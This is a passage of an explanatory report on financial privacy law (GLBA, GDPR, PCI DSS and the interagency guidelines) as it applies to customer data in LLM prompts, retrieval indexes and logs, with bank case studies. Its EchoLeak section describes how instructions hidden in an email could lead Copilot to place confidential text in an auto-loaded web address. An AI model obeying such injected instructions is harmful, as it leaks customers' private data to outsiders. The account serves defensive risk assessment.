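# How financial privacy law applies to data in LLM prompts

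## How customer data travels through a prompt, and which laws follow it

Financial privacy law governs how banks, lenders, brokers and payment firms share, protect and dispose of the information they hold about people. In the United States, the main federal statute is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers banks along with most other organisations. The card networks also impose a security standard, PCI DSS, by contract. All three existed before financial firms began sending customer records to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

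A prompt is everything that software sends to a model in one request, including instructions, the user's text, attached files and any documents added along the way. These regimes impose duties based on the kind of information and who handles it, and none has a special category for prompts. Applying them therefore starts with establishing which text went where and who kept a copy.

### One question and the copies it leaves

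Suppose a loan officer types "Why did Ana Ruiz miss her March payment?" into a bank's internal assistant, one with a common design. The question is now in the officer's browser and on the bank's server. It is already sensitive because it reveals that Ruiz has a loan and has fallen behind on it.

The model doesn't contain Ruiz's account details, so the assistant has to look them up. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks compiled by members of an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes the usual method. Software converts the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the bank's own documents in a database called a vector store. It then returns the closest matches as passages of text, called the retrieved context. For Ruiz, these might be her payment history, a note of a phone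 call in which she mentioned losing her job, and a letter asking for more time. Retrieval usually exposes far more than the question did. FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share security information, notes in *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) that pieces of data that are harmless one by one can become sensitive once a model connects them.

The search index is also a copy of the bank's files, and it existed before the officer typed anything. The bank built it by running the files through an embedding model, which turns text into numbers. If an outside company supplies that model, the files went to that company at the time. FINOS cites research that recovered the original text from embeddings with high fidelity, so a bank that deletes Ruiz's letter from its document system but not from the index still has a copy of it.

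Next the assistant combines its standing instructions, the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt and sends it to the model provider, the company that runs the model. Encryption protects the text only until it arrives. Other companies may handle the request along the way. For example, when a request goes to one of OpenAI's US or European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt it within that region.

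The model's answer is a new record. It may restate the most personal facts in the loan file in two sentences, and the officer may well paste it into an email or back into the file. It may also be wrong, as in FINOS's example of a loan summary that invents a past bankruptcy. A false summary is still a record about the customer it names.

The bank's assistant will then normally save the prompt and the answer in a chat log for audit or debugging, and the provider may keep its own log. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and OpenAI usually keeps them for up to 30 days. Some features also need to store content to work, so conversation histories, uploaded files and vector stores hosted at OpenAI generally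 stay there until the API customer deletes them.

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing, with stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists one exception, for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The term also does not cover some features that store data, including hosted vector stores, so a bank with zero data retention could still keep its whole customer index on OpenAI's servers.

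Providers may also temporarily cache the intermediate values that a model computes for each piece of text in a prompt, so that the next prompt with the same opening runs faster. OpenAI stores these values encrypted, for no more than a day, on the machines that run the model. The paper *OpenPcc* (2026) cites studies in which researchers reconstructed prompts from such values cached without encryption.

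The last place Ruiz's file could be copied is into a future model. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, so on ordinary business terms the file should not end up there. If a provider did train on it, the model could memorise parts of the file and output them to other users, and nobody could delete Ruiz's data from the model as they would delete a row from a database.

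### Why the provider's machines read the text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each one into numbers, and multiplies those numbers by billions of stored weights. Ordinary encryption scrambles the patterns that arithmetic depends on, so the machine has to decrypt the prompt before processing it. *OpenPcc* points out that a provider controlling both the hardware and the software can therefore read the whole prompt.

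Fully homomorphic encryption offers a way round this. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can open. The method works, but it is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model took 366 seconds to process a 128-token input, roughly a paragraph, on one high-end H100 chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.3 seconds for a prompt of the same length and a model of the same size, using eight H100s. Ruiz's loan file might run to many thousands of tokens, so a bank is unlikely to run its assistant this way soon.

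Sealed hardware is closer to practical use. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the memory it works in, so an operator who inspects the machine from outside sees only scrambled data. Before sending anything, the customer's software can also check a signed report of what the machine is running. The *OpenPcc* prototype, built on commercial Intel and NVIDIA parts, added a single-digit percentage to the model's computing time per request, not counting the overhead of the hardware protection itself. The text still exists in readable form inside the sealed area, but the hardware limits who can get at it.

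### Where the model runs

With a locally hosted model, the bank downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own machines. The prompt, the cache and every log stay with the bank, and no model provider receives anything. The bank alone is responsible for those copies of the data. A model described as "local" may still run on virtual servers rented from a cloud company, which may be able to inspect the servers' memory unless the hardware prevents it.

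A cloud-hosted model receives the prompt over the network under a business contract, either with the model's developer or with a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. The developer may still receive data when the customer uses a platform. In mid-2026 the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, listed only one permitted data setting for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that setting shared data with the model's provider. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page for its most capable systems, applies a default minimum retention period wherever customers use those models, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Eligible customers can obtain zero data retention for some of these models for a limited time. In other arrangements the platform does the monitoring. The late-2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* described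 how Microsoft's own systems and staff analysed prompts and answers for abuse. Even a bank that already trusts its cloud vendor therefore has to check, for each model, whether the developer also receives the text.

A public chatbot is the worst case for the bank. If the loan officer pastes Ruiz's file into a personal account, the chatbot company receives it under the terms the officer accepted as a private user. The bank has no contract covering that transfer, no log of it, and no right to demand deletion. The company may also train on the conversation, depending on the product and the user's settings. FS-ISAC sensibly tells firms to teach staff that putting classified information into a mass-market chatbot is unacceptable, but this works only if staff comply.

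| Arrangement | Who receives the prompt | Whose contract governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Locally hosted model | The bank, and possibly its server host | The bank's contract with the host, if there is one |
| Cloud-hosted model | The model's developer, a cloud platform, or both | The bank's business terms |
| Public chatbot | The chatbot company | The employee's personal terms |

### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

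GLBA's privacy rule, which for most firms is Regulation P, determines whether the bank may send Ruiz's details to a model provider in a prompt. Subject to exceptions, a financial institution may not give a consumer's protected information to an unaffiliated company unless it has sent the required notices and the consumer has not opted out. GLBA's security rules require the bank to protect the details both before and after it shares them. The bank must have a written programme of safeguards and bind its service providers by contract to protect the data as well.

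Banks follow the federal banking agencies' Interagency Guidelines. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, a compliance guide for smaller institutions, defines a service provider as any party that is permitted access to customer information through services it provides directly to the institution. Its example is a company that "directly obtains, processes, stores, or transmits" such information on the institution's behalf. Under that wording, a model provider that processes a prompt and keeps nothing is still a service provider. A provider whose staff cannot open the sealed machine is a harder case because the definition depends on access, but the word "processes" suggests that it is a service provider too.

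Which regulator enforces all this depends on the firm. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for GLBA divides the work among the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal functional regulators (the agencies that supervise particular kinds of financial firm), state insurance authorities and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In practice:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency covers national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the state-chartered banks between them, and the National Credit Union Administration has federally insured credit unions.
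- The Securities and Exchange Commission covers brokers and investment advisers. Pepper and Ross (2023), in *GLBA Privacy & Data Security*, list futures commission merchants and commodity trading advisors under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.
- State authorities cover insurers.
- The FTC covers most of what remains, including many mortgage lenders and payment companies, under its own Safeguards Rule. The Federal Trade Commission's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) extended that rule to "finders", companies that bring buyers and sellers together.

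The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces the privacy rule against many of these firms but has no authority over the GLBA security standards. Pepper and Ross also note that more than one regulator can oversee the same company. So two lenders could buy the same assistant from the same vendor and face different security rules if only one of them is a bank.

GLBA protects nonpublic personal information (NPI), which consists of personally identifiable financial information that is not publicly available and lists derived from such information. Personally identifiable financial information includes what a person writes on an application, what the firm learns from transactions, and the fact that someone is a customer. The officer's typed question therefore contains NPI even before the assistant retrieves any documents. GLBA covers only financial products for personal, family or household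 use, so if Ruiz had borrowed to buy stock for her shop, it would not cover her loan file.

#### Consumers and customers

GLBA distinguishes between consumers and customers. A consumer is an individual who seeks or obtains a financial product for personal use, even once. A customer is a consumer who has a continuing relationship with the firm, such as a borrower with an open loan. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission added both definitions from its privacy rule to the Safeguards Rule without intending to change their meaning.

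The privacy rule protects consumers, while the security rules protect customer information, meaning records that contain NPI about a customer. Suppose Ben Cole, another invented person, applies for a car loan. The bank obtains his credit report, has the assistant summarise it, and turns him down. Applying made Cole a consumer, so the privacy rule limits whom the bank may give his report to. But he never became a customer, so his report is what the guidelines call "consumer information", and only the guidelines' disposal requirements apply to it. The Federal Reserve illustrates the term with almost the same example, a credit report on someone who applies for a loan but does not get it.

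Oddly, the guidelines cover Cole's report only when the bank disposes of it. Their provisions on access controls, encryption and incident response do not apply while the bank is using it. The disposal duty still matters for prompts, because an old report can easily remain in the provider's log or the search index, and the bank must require by contract that any service provider with access to such information take appropriate measures to dispose of it. Other laws, such as state data-breach statutes, may cover the report before disposal.

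A single prompt can contain both kinds of data. The Federal Reserve also lists a credit report on a person who guarantees a loan as consumer information. If Ruiz's brother guaranteed her loan, the assistant might retrieve his credit report along with her payment history. The full security rules would cover her payment history, but only the disposal rules would cover his credit report. Few banks would want to build a system to treat two paragraphs of one prompt differently, and it is simpler to protect everything at the level customer information requires.

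### GDPR and PCI DSS

GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not distinguish between consumers and customers. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Cole's rejected application and the brother's guarantee therefore get the same basic protection as Ruiz's loan, as would Ruiz's borrowing for her shop if she traded in her own name. GDPR binds organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Its duties fall on controllers, who decide why and how to use the data, and on processors, who handle it for controllers. National data protection authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue for compensation. People can demand erasure in some circumstances,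 but FS-ISAC observes that a firm can comply only if it can trace where the person's data has gone, which is harder in free text than in a database.

PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is an industry standard, not a statute, and it binds merchants, banks, payment processors and their suppliers through contracts. It is published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded in 2006. It applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data, or whose systems could affect the security of that data. It covers the card number, together with details such as the cardholder's name and the expiry date, and sets stricter limits on security codes, PINs and the full contents of the stripe or chip. The card networks and the banks that process merchants' payments enforce the standard, and the consequences can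 include financial penalties and, in extreme cases, loss of the right to take cards. The standard doesn't cover Ruiz's loan account number, but it would cover a debit card number that she read out over the phone and a clerk typed into the call note. That number would enter the prompt with the rest of the note.

### The copies from one request

The holders below assume a cloud-hosted model. With a local model, the bank takes the provider's place in every row.

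| Copy | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | The borrower's name and the missed payment | The bank |
| Retrieved context | Passages from the loan file | The bank, until it adds them to the prompt |
| Request sent to the provider | Instructions, question and retrieved context together | The model provider, and sometimes a cloud platform or network company |
| Answer | A summary of the file, possibly with errors | The bank, and the provider if it stores responses |
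| Bank's chat log | Prompts and answers | The bank or its software supplier |
| Provider's monitoring log | Prompts, answers and classifier results | The provider or cloud platform, unless zero data retention applies |
| Search index | Embeddings, usually with the passages themselves | The bank, or a provider that hosts the index |
| Cache | Intermediate values that may reveal the prompt | Whoever runs the model |
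| Training data | Prompts and answers, if the terms allow their use | The model's developer |

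## A bank assistant that searches customer files: the interagency security guidelines

An assistant that a bank has approved can still show customer data to the wrong person. Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answer an employee's question by searching the documents, chat messages and email that the employee has permission to open. In a large organisation, employees often have access to far more than their jobs require.

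The main security rules for a bank's customer information are the Interagency Guidelines, which have applied since July 2001. Each banking agency has its own nearly identical version. The Federal Reserve's version applies to "customer information systems", a term that includes every method a bank has for handling customer information, from first collecting it to sending it elsewhere and finally destroying it. That definition covers the assistant, its search index and the connection to the model provider.

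The guidelines require a bank to assess its risks, train its staff, test its main controls, dispose of data properly and oversee its service providers. The bank must also consider eight listed security measures, including access controls, encryption and monitoring, and adopt the ones it concludes are appropriate. If it decides against a measure, its written risk assessment has to support that decision.

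### What each clause asks of the assistant

The guidelines don't mention prompts or embeddings. For an assistant of this kind, the main clauses would mean roughly the following.

| Clause | Prompt | Search index | Retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (III.B) | Trace where each request goes and who can read it there | List the folders and mailboxes it covers, and note which hold messages from outsiders | Work out what each group of employees could pull up |
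| Access controls (III.C.1.a) | Tie every request to a logged-in employee | Store each file's permissions with its passages | Remove passages the employee may not see before the model receives them |
| Encryption (III.C.1.c) | Encrypt it on the way to the provider | Encrypt the stored passages and the embeddings | Encrypt it between the index and the assistant |
| Monitoring (III.C.1.f) | Look for signs of attack, such as hidden instructions | Watch for bulk reading and unexpected permission changes | Record which files reached which employee |
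| Disposal (III.C.4) | Delete old copies from chat logs | Delete passages along with their source file | Delete answers that repeat the passages |
| Service providers (III.D) | Bind the model provider by contract | Bind any company that hosts the index or computes the embeddings | Check that the provider's contract covers attached passages as well as typed text |
| Board report (III.F) | Report on provider arrangements | Report the results of permission tests | Report cases in which employees saw files they should not have |

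**Risk assessment.** The bank must identify "reasonably foreseeable" threats to customer information, estimate how likely and how damaging each one is, and judge whether its controls are good enough. The Federal Reserve's compliance guide requires the bank to update this assessment before changing a system, so the bank must do this before launching the assistant. The guide also rejects assessments that list a product's common weaknesses without looking at how the bank has set it up. A vendor's security report on Copilot therefore can't replace the bank's own assessment, because the vendor doesn't know which of the bank's folders are open to all staff.

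The assessment has to cover alteration of records as well as disclosure. A bank should consider whether it could spot unauthorised changes to customer records and rebuild the originals. Both tasks become harder when employees paste the assistant's summaries, some of them wrong, into customer files.

**Access controls** matter most for retrieved context. In a well-built assistant, the index stores each passage with a list of who may open its source file. When an employee asks a question, the software checks who is asking, discards every passage that person may not open, and picks the best matches from the rest. It has to do this before the model receives any of the text. A standing instruction telling the model not to reveal wealth clients' files to tellers is a much weaker control, because the model would already have the files and might not follow the instruction.

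The filter can fail in several ways. Some assistants search through a single account that can read everything, so the results don't depend on who is asking. If the index copies permissions only once a night, the assistant can keep showing a file for hours after the bank restricts it. And when an employee saves an assistant's summary of a restricted file in a shared folder, the assistant may index the summary under the folder's looser permissions.

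The same clause covers employees whom a fraudster tricks into giving out customer information. A caller posing as a customer could once learn only what the teller could find during the call. An assistant that summarises everything the bank holds about that customer gives the teller much more to reveal by mistake.

**Encryption.** The encryption clause covers information in transit and in storage on systems that unauthorised people might reach. It does not cover data in use, so a bank need not buy sealed hardware to comply. The agencies set no encryption standard. The index needs the same protection as the original files, since researchers have recovered text from embeddings. Encryption does not stop an employee who has logged in properly from reading the files, because the system decrypts them for anyone with permission.

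The monitoring clause concerns attacks and intrusions. When an employee asks an ordinary question and receives the wrong customer's file, the event doesn't look like either one. To catch such cases, the bank has to record which files the assistant retrieved and for whom. The record can list file names and times without copying the text, so it doesn't create another store of customer data.

**Disposal.** The Federal Reserve warns that data often remains on storage media after erasure and that others can recover it. The assistant's index and chat logs may also keep text that the bank has deleted elsewhere. The guidelines require proper disposal but set no deadline for it. The bank also needs a way to find consumer information, such as Ben Cole's credit report, in the index.

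**Service providers.** The bank must choose its providers carefully, bind them by contract and, if its risk assessment shows a need, check that they comply. It can rely on independent audits and summaries of test results. Providers sometimes redact these documents, so the bank should make sure that enough remains for an accurate review. The contract should also require the provider to report security incidents to the bank.

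The full text of the guidelines covers anyone who "maintains, processes, or otherwise is permitted access to" customer information while providing services directly to the bank. The word "otherwise" implies that processing is itself a form of access, which strengthens the case that the guidelines cover a provider even if its staff cannot open the sealed machine.

The word "directly" is less helpful when the assistant's vendor sends prompts to a model that another company runs. That company serves the vendor, so it is probably not the bank's service provider under this definition. The bank can control what the model company does with customer data only through the vendor's contract, and should check that the contract passes on the same duties.

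Staff need training in how to use the assistant safely, and the bank must regularly test its key controls. People who did not build the security programme must carry out or review the tests. One useful test is to log in to the assistant as a teller and ask for information that tellers should not see. The board, or one of its committees, approves the written programme and receives a report at least annually on matters such as risk decisions, test results and breaches. The guidelines do not require the board or committee to approve each new product.

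### The teller and the wealth client's file

Suppose a customer named Helen Brandt asks a teller, Joe Marsh, about a delayed transfer. Marsh types into the assistant, "Is there anything I should know about Helen Brandt's accounts?"

Two years earlier, the bank's wealth department set up a folder for a short project and, to save time, shared it with the whole bank. The folder holds Brandt's trust documents, a list of her investments and a note about her divorce. No teller has opened it, mainly because no teller knew it was there. The assistant searches everything Marsh has permission to open, and this folder matches his question best. The assistant adds three passages from the folder to the prompt, and Marsh reads a summary of Brandt's wealth and divorce.

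The assistant's permission filter worked as designed. It checked whether Marsh could open the folder, and the folder's settings wrongly allowed him to.

The bank mainly breached the access-control clause. Its own policy limited wealth files to wealth staff, so it had already concluded that this restriction was appropriate, and the guidelines required the bank to enforce it. The bank might reply that Marsh was "authorized" because its system let him in, but that argument is weak because it would treat every mistake in a folder's settings as an authorization. The breach began two years before anyone installed the assistant, which made the files easier to find because employees no longer had to go looking for the folder.

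If the bank launched the assistant without first checking who could open which files, it also broke the risk-assessment clause. Overly broad permissions are a well-known weakness of shared folders, and the consequences are much worse when an assistant searches all of those folders.

A permission review before launch would have stopped the disclosure. The bank could have listed every folder open to all staff, closed the ones containing customer files, and kept the wealth department's folders out of the index until it had finished. Most of the other controls would not have helped:

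- Encryption would have made no difference, because Marsh had logged in properly.
- A record of retrieved files would have revealed the problem only afterwards.
- A stronger contract with the model provider would not have changed what Marsh saw.

Correcting the folder's permissions fixes the cause but leaves copies in the chat logs and perhaps in Marsh's email. The bank has to find these copies before it can dispose of them. Separate rules on incident notices determine whether the bank must also tell Brandt or its regulator.

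The guidelines exclude a bank's subsidiaries that are brokers or investment advisers, which follow other regulators' rules. If Brandt's investments were with such a subsidiary, the subsidiary's own files would fall outside the guidelines. But Brandt also has an account at the bank, so the guidelines cover any record the bank maintains that contains her nonpublic personal information, including a copy of the subsidiary's file in the bank's index.

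### EchoLeak and the "reasonably foreseeable" test

Marsh was an employee, but outsiders may also be able to exploit an assistant. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider extract an organisation's data by sending an email. The recipient would not have had to click on anything.

The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, the software could retrieve the email and add it to the prompt along with the organisation's files. The model might then follow the email's instructions and put confidential text from the prompt into a web address in its answer. The recipient's software would load that address automatically, as it would to display an image, sending the text to the attacker.

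The attack could reach whatever Copilot could retrieve for the email's recipient, including email, documents and chat messages. It worked within the recipient's permissions, so folders shared too widely would have increased the damage. If Marsh had received the email, the sender could have reached Brandt's file. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers.

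That fix closed this route, but the general technique, prompt injection, remains a threat because a language model receives instructions and documents together as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Neither the guidelines nor the compliance guide mentions prompt injection, and the agencies last updated the guide's web page in 2013. Still, the Federal Reserve expects a bank whose systems connect to the internet or to any outside party to assess the foreseeable threats from that connection. An assistant that reads incoming email lets any outside sender put text into a prompt alongside customer files.

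The better reading of the guidelines is that a bank using this kind of assistant must now include prompt injection in its risk assessment. Security researchers had been writing about prompt injection since 2022, but before June 2025 a bank could perhaps have argued that such an attack on a mainstream office product was only theoretical. That argument is hard to sustain after EchoLeak.

The bank has to estimate how likely a leak is and how much damage it could do, then decide whether its controls are adequate, but it isn't automatically at fault if a leak occurs. It might accept the vendor's filters for most staff but keep outside email out of the assistant's searches for employees who handle wealth accounts. It might also stop answers from loading outside links. A bank that never considered the risk would have a deficient assessment even if nobody attacked it.

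### What supervisors ask about generative AI

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to a footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. In the accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also announced plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

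This exclusion has limited importance for privacy. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses from a credit model that underestimates defaults. Even if it had covered language models, it would not have specified who could see Brandt's file. The Interagency Guidelines already require the bank to control that access, whatever technology it uses. SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

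Federal examiners are asking banks about customer data anyway, according to *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 news report in The Daily Record. Three unnamed people familiar with the examinations said examiners asked detailed questions about how banks safeguard client data, oversee vendors and subcontractors, and shut a system down if necessary. Examiners also asked whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, the weakness that exposed Brandt's file. One of the three said AI now comes up in every bank examination. The sources said the agencies were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses. The OCC did not respond to the reporters and the Federal Reserve declined to comment, so the account is unconfirmed.

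In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state supervisors, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting banks' AI. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The material covers the generative systems that the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, with expectations about how banks document their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). A state-chartered bank should therefore be ready to show its state examiner how it controls an assistant like Marsh's.

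Banks that want a list of controls can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026. A partnership of financial firms and regulators, led by the US Treasury, adapted it from a general AI framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, describes a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix of about 230 control objectives. The objectives cover subjects including data quality and origin, vendor risk, cyberattacks and human oversight, and the controls scale with the firm's size and its use of AI.

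The framework was one of six planned resources, all due by the end of that month, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Another was a glossary of AI terms, intended for bank examiners as well as bankers, according to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*. None of these resources is binding, but Krieg DeVault expects regulators and auditors to use the framework as a reference point. Krieg DeVault advises banks to compare their existing controls with the framework, keep an inventory of all the AI they use, and update their vendor contracts. The inventory matters most for an assistant that searches everything, because a bank cannot assess a tool if it doesn't know its staff are using it.

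### Whether the existing rules are enough

Bankers and commentators disagree about what the gap in the federal guidance means. Some think the existing rules are adequate, though part of this group wants regulators to explain how they apply. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity could create barriers to using AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion column, interprets the exclusion as an admission that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework. The column argues that banks' existing duties continue and that a contract with a model provider may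 protect data without controlling how employees use the tool. For example, Marsh's bank could still have shown him Brandt's file even if its contract had been excellent.

Others think the lack of guidance leaves banks to guess. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion column, agrees that the old guidance suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The columnist expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, with no agreed standard for a good answer. Some of the questions are about privacy, such as whether the bank can show that employees aren't typing in confidential details of client relationships, and whether anyone reviews prompt logs for their meaning or software only searches them for keywords. A keyword search for Social Security numbers would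 miss the note about Brandt's divorce.

Politicians have raised similar concerns. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, and that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat warned that recent federal policies, which make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If so, clearer rules alone would achieve little, because examiners would still find it hard to press a bank that ignored the rules.

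The first camp has the better case on Brandt's file. The guidelines required the bank to assess the assistant before launch and to enforce its own access policy, without any new rule about AI. The second camp is more persuasive about proof of compliance, because the guidelines do not specify how many test questions a bank should try, how often it should try them, or whether someone must read the prompt logs. Two careful banks could settle on quite different practices and learn only at their next examination whether either was good enough.

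OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excluded (OCC, 2026, footnote). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a bank's data governance may cover new data created through prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs. The framework's privacy part lists access, retention, deletion and vendors' use of data among the points to consider, and suggests revisiting them when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

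These are the copies that remain after Marsh's question, and a bank can at least learn from the framework that examiners may ask about them. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC wrote it for examiners of the banks it supervises, so most state-chartered banks will have to look to their own supervisors.

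## Customer records in an unapproved AI tool: Community Bank, 2026

Helen Brandt's bank had approved the assistant that exposed her file, but employees also send customer records to AI tools that their employer has never reviewed, a practice known as shadow AI. In May 2026, the parent company of a small Pennsylvania bank became the first to report such a case to US investors as a material cybersecurity incident, according to an alert by the law firm WSGR.

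Community Bank runs branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia. On 5 May 2026, it learned that someone had handled customer information in an unauthorized AI application, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) filed by its parent, CB Financial Services. US public companies file a Form 8-K to disclose important events between their regular reports. The data included customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The bank took steps to secure the information and began an investigation with outside cybersecurity advisers. On 7 May, the parent judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, and it filed the report on 11 May. Payments, core systems and customers' access to their accounts kept working throughout.

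The company's filing omitted the number of customers affected and the name of the tool, and neither was public when WSGR wrote on 28 May. The bank gave a fuller account in June. According to *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026), an employee had uploaded the customer records, and the bank says it contacted the vendor before a model could train on the data. The bank's account doesn't cover what the vendor kept in its logs.

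The parent company's July earnings release, CB Financial Services (2026), does not mention the incident. It attributes a $54,000 rise in contracted services from the same quarter a year earlier to outsourced information security, but does not connect the increase to the upload. MarketBeat's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026), an incomplete list, shows no amended version of the May report by mid-August. Several plaintiffs' law firms announced investigations, and one of them, CohenMalad, invited customers who had received a breach notice to contact it. Law firms use such announcements to find clients, and the announcements are not lawsuits or evidence that anyone misused the data.

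### Who has to be told

A bank in this position may owe notice to several audiences, and each duty has its own trigger.

| Audience | Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank regulator | 2005 response guidance | Unauthorized access to or use of sensitive customer information | As soon as possible |
| Federal bank regulator | 36-hour rule | Serious disruption, actual or reasonably likely | 36 hours after the bank determines that the rule applies |
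| Customers | 2005 response guidance | Misuse that has occurred or is reasonably possible | As soon as possible |
| Investors | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company judges it material |
| State residents and officials | State breach laws | Varies by state | Often 30 to 90 days |

The Federal Trade Commission's own breach-notice requirement covers non-bank firms, and GDPR's 72-hour notice would matter only if European law applied to the bank.

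### The 2005 guidance, step by step

*Interagency Guidance on Response Programs for Unauthorized Access to Customer Information* (Federal Register, 2005) contains the main federal instructions for a bank that has lost control of customer data. The banking agencies published it as a supplement to the Interagency Guidelines. It mostly uses the word "should", and the agencies call it an interpretation. But they consider whether a bank has such a response programme when they evaluate its security, so few banks would treat it as optional.

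One commenter on the draft argued that Congress had authorized standards only for preventing breaches, not for responding to them. The agencies replied that GLBA also requires protection against harmful use of customer information. A customer who is told about a leak can put a fraud alert on their credit file before a thief opens an account, so the notice can prevent harm.

The guidance covers the same customer information as the Interagency Guidelines, so it would not cover any business accounts in the uploaded file. It also excludes information that customers give to an outsider themselves. For example, a customer who pastes a bank statement into a chatbot does not trigger any duty for the bank. The guidance applies to the Community Bank case because an employee supplied the records.

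**Was the access or use unauthorized?** The agencies' standard covers unauthorized use as well as unauthorized access. The employee may have been allowed to open the records, but the bank had not authorized putting them into this application. The vendor is also an unauthorized party if holding a copy counts as access. The Interagency Guidelines treat processing as a form of access when they define service providers, and it would be strange to read "access" more narrowly when the recipient has no contract.

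**Was the information sensitive?** Under the guidance, sensitive customer information means a customer's name, address or telephone number together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, an account or card number, or a PIN or password that opens the account. Any other combination that would let someone into the account also counts. Names with Social Security numbers therefore qualify. Because the definition is built around identity theft, the note about Brandt's divorce would not qualify, though she might mind that disclosure more than any other. Her trust documents would qualify if they showed an account number beside her name.

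The bank then has five things to do.

1. **Assess the incident.** The bank has to find out which systems and what types of information the incident involved. After an upload, that means recovering the file and the employee's whole history with the tool, including the answers. An answer may repeat the customer data, and the employee may have saved it somewhere else.
2. **Tell the primary federal regulator as soon as possible.** For a state-chartered bank such as this one, that is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The trigger is awareness of unauthorized access to or use of sensitive customer information. There is no minimum number of customers, and the bank doesn't get to wait until it has decided whether misuse is likely. CB Financial Services said it had been in touch with its regulators by the time it filed.
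3. **Involve law enforcement where a crime may have occurred.** The bank may have to file a suspicious activity report, the standard form for alerting the US authorities to possible financial crime. WSGR presumes that the employee wanted to work faster. A bank has to investigate before it can rely on an innocent explanation like that.
4. **Contain the incident while preserving evidence.** The guidance gives the examples of monitoring, freezing or closing accounts. With an AI tool, the urgent step is to get the vendor to stop using the data and delete it. But immediate deletion could also destroy the best evidence of what the vendor held and who opened it. A careful bank would ask for the account history and access records first, or ask the vendor to lock the file until someone has copied them.
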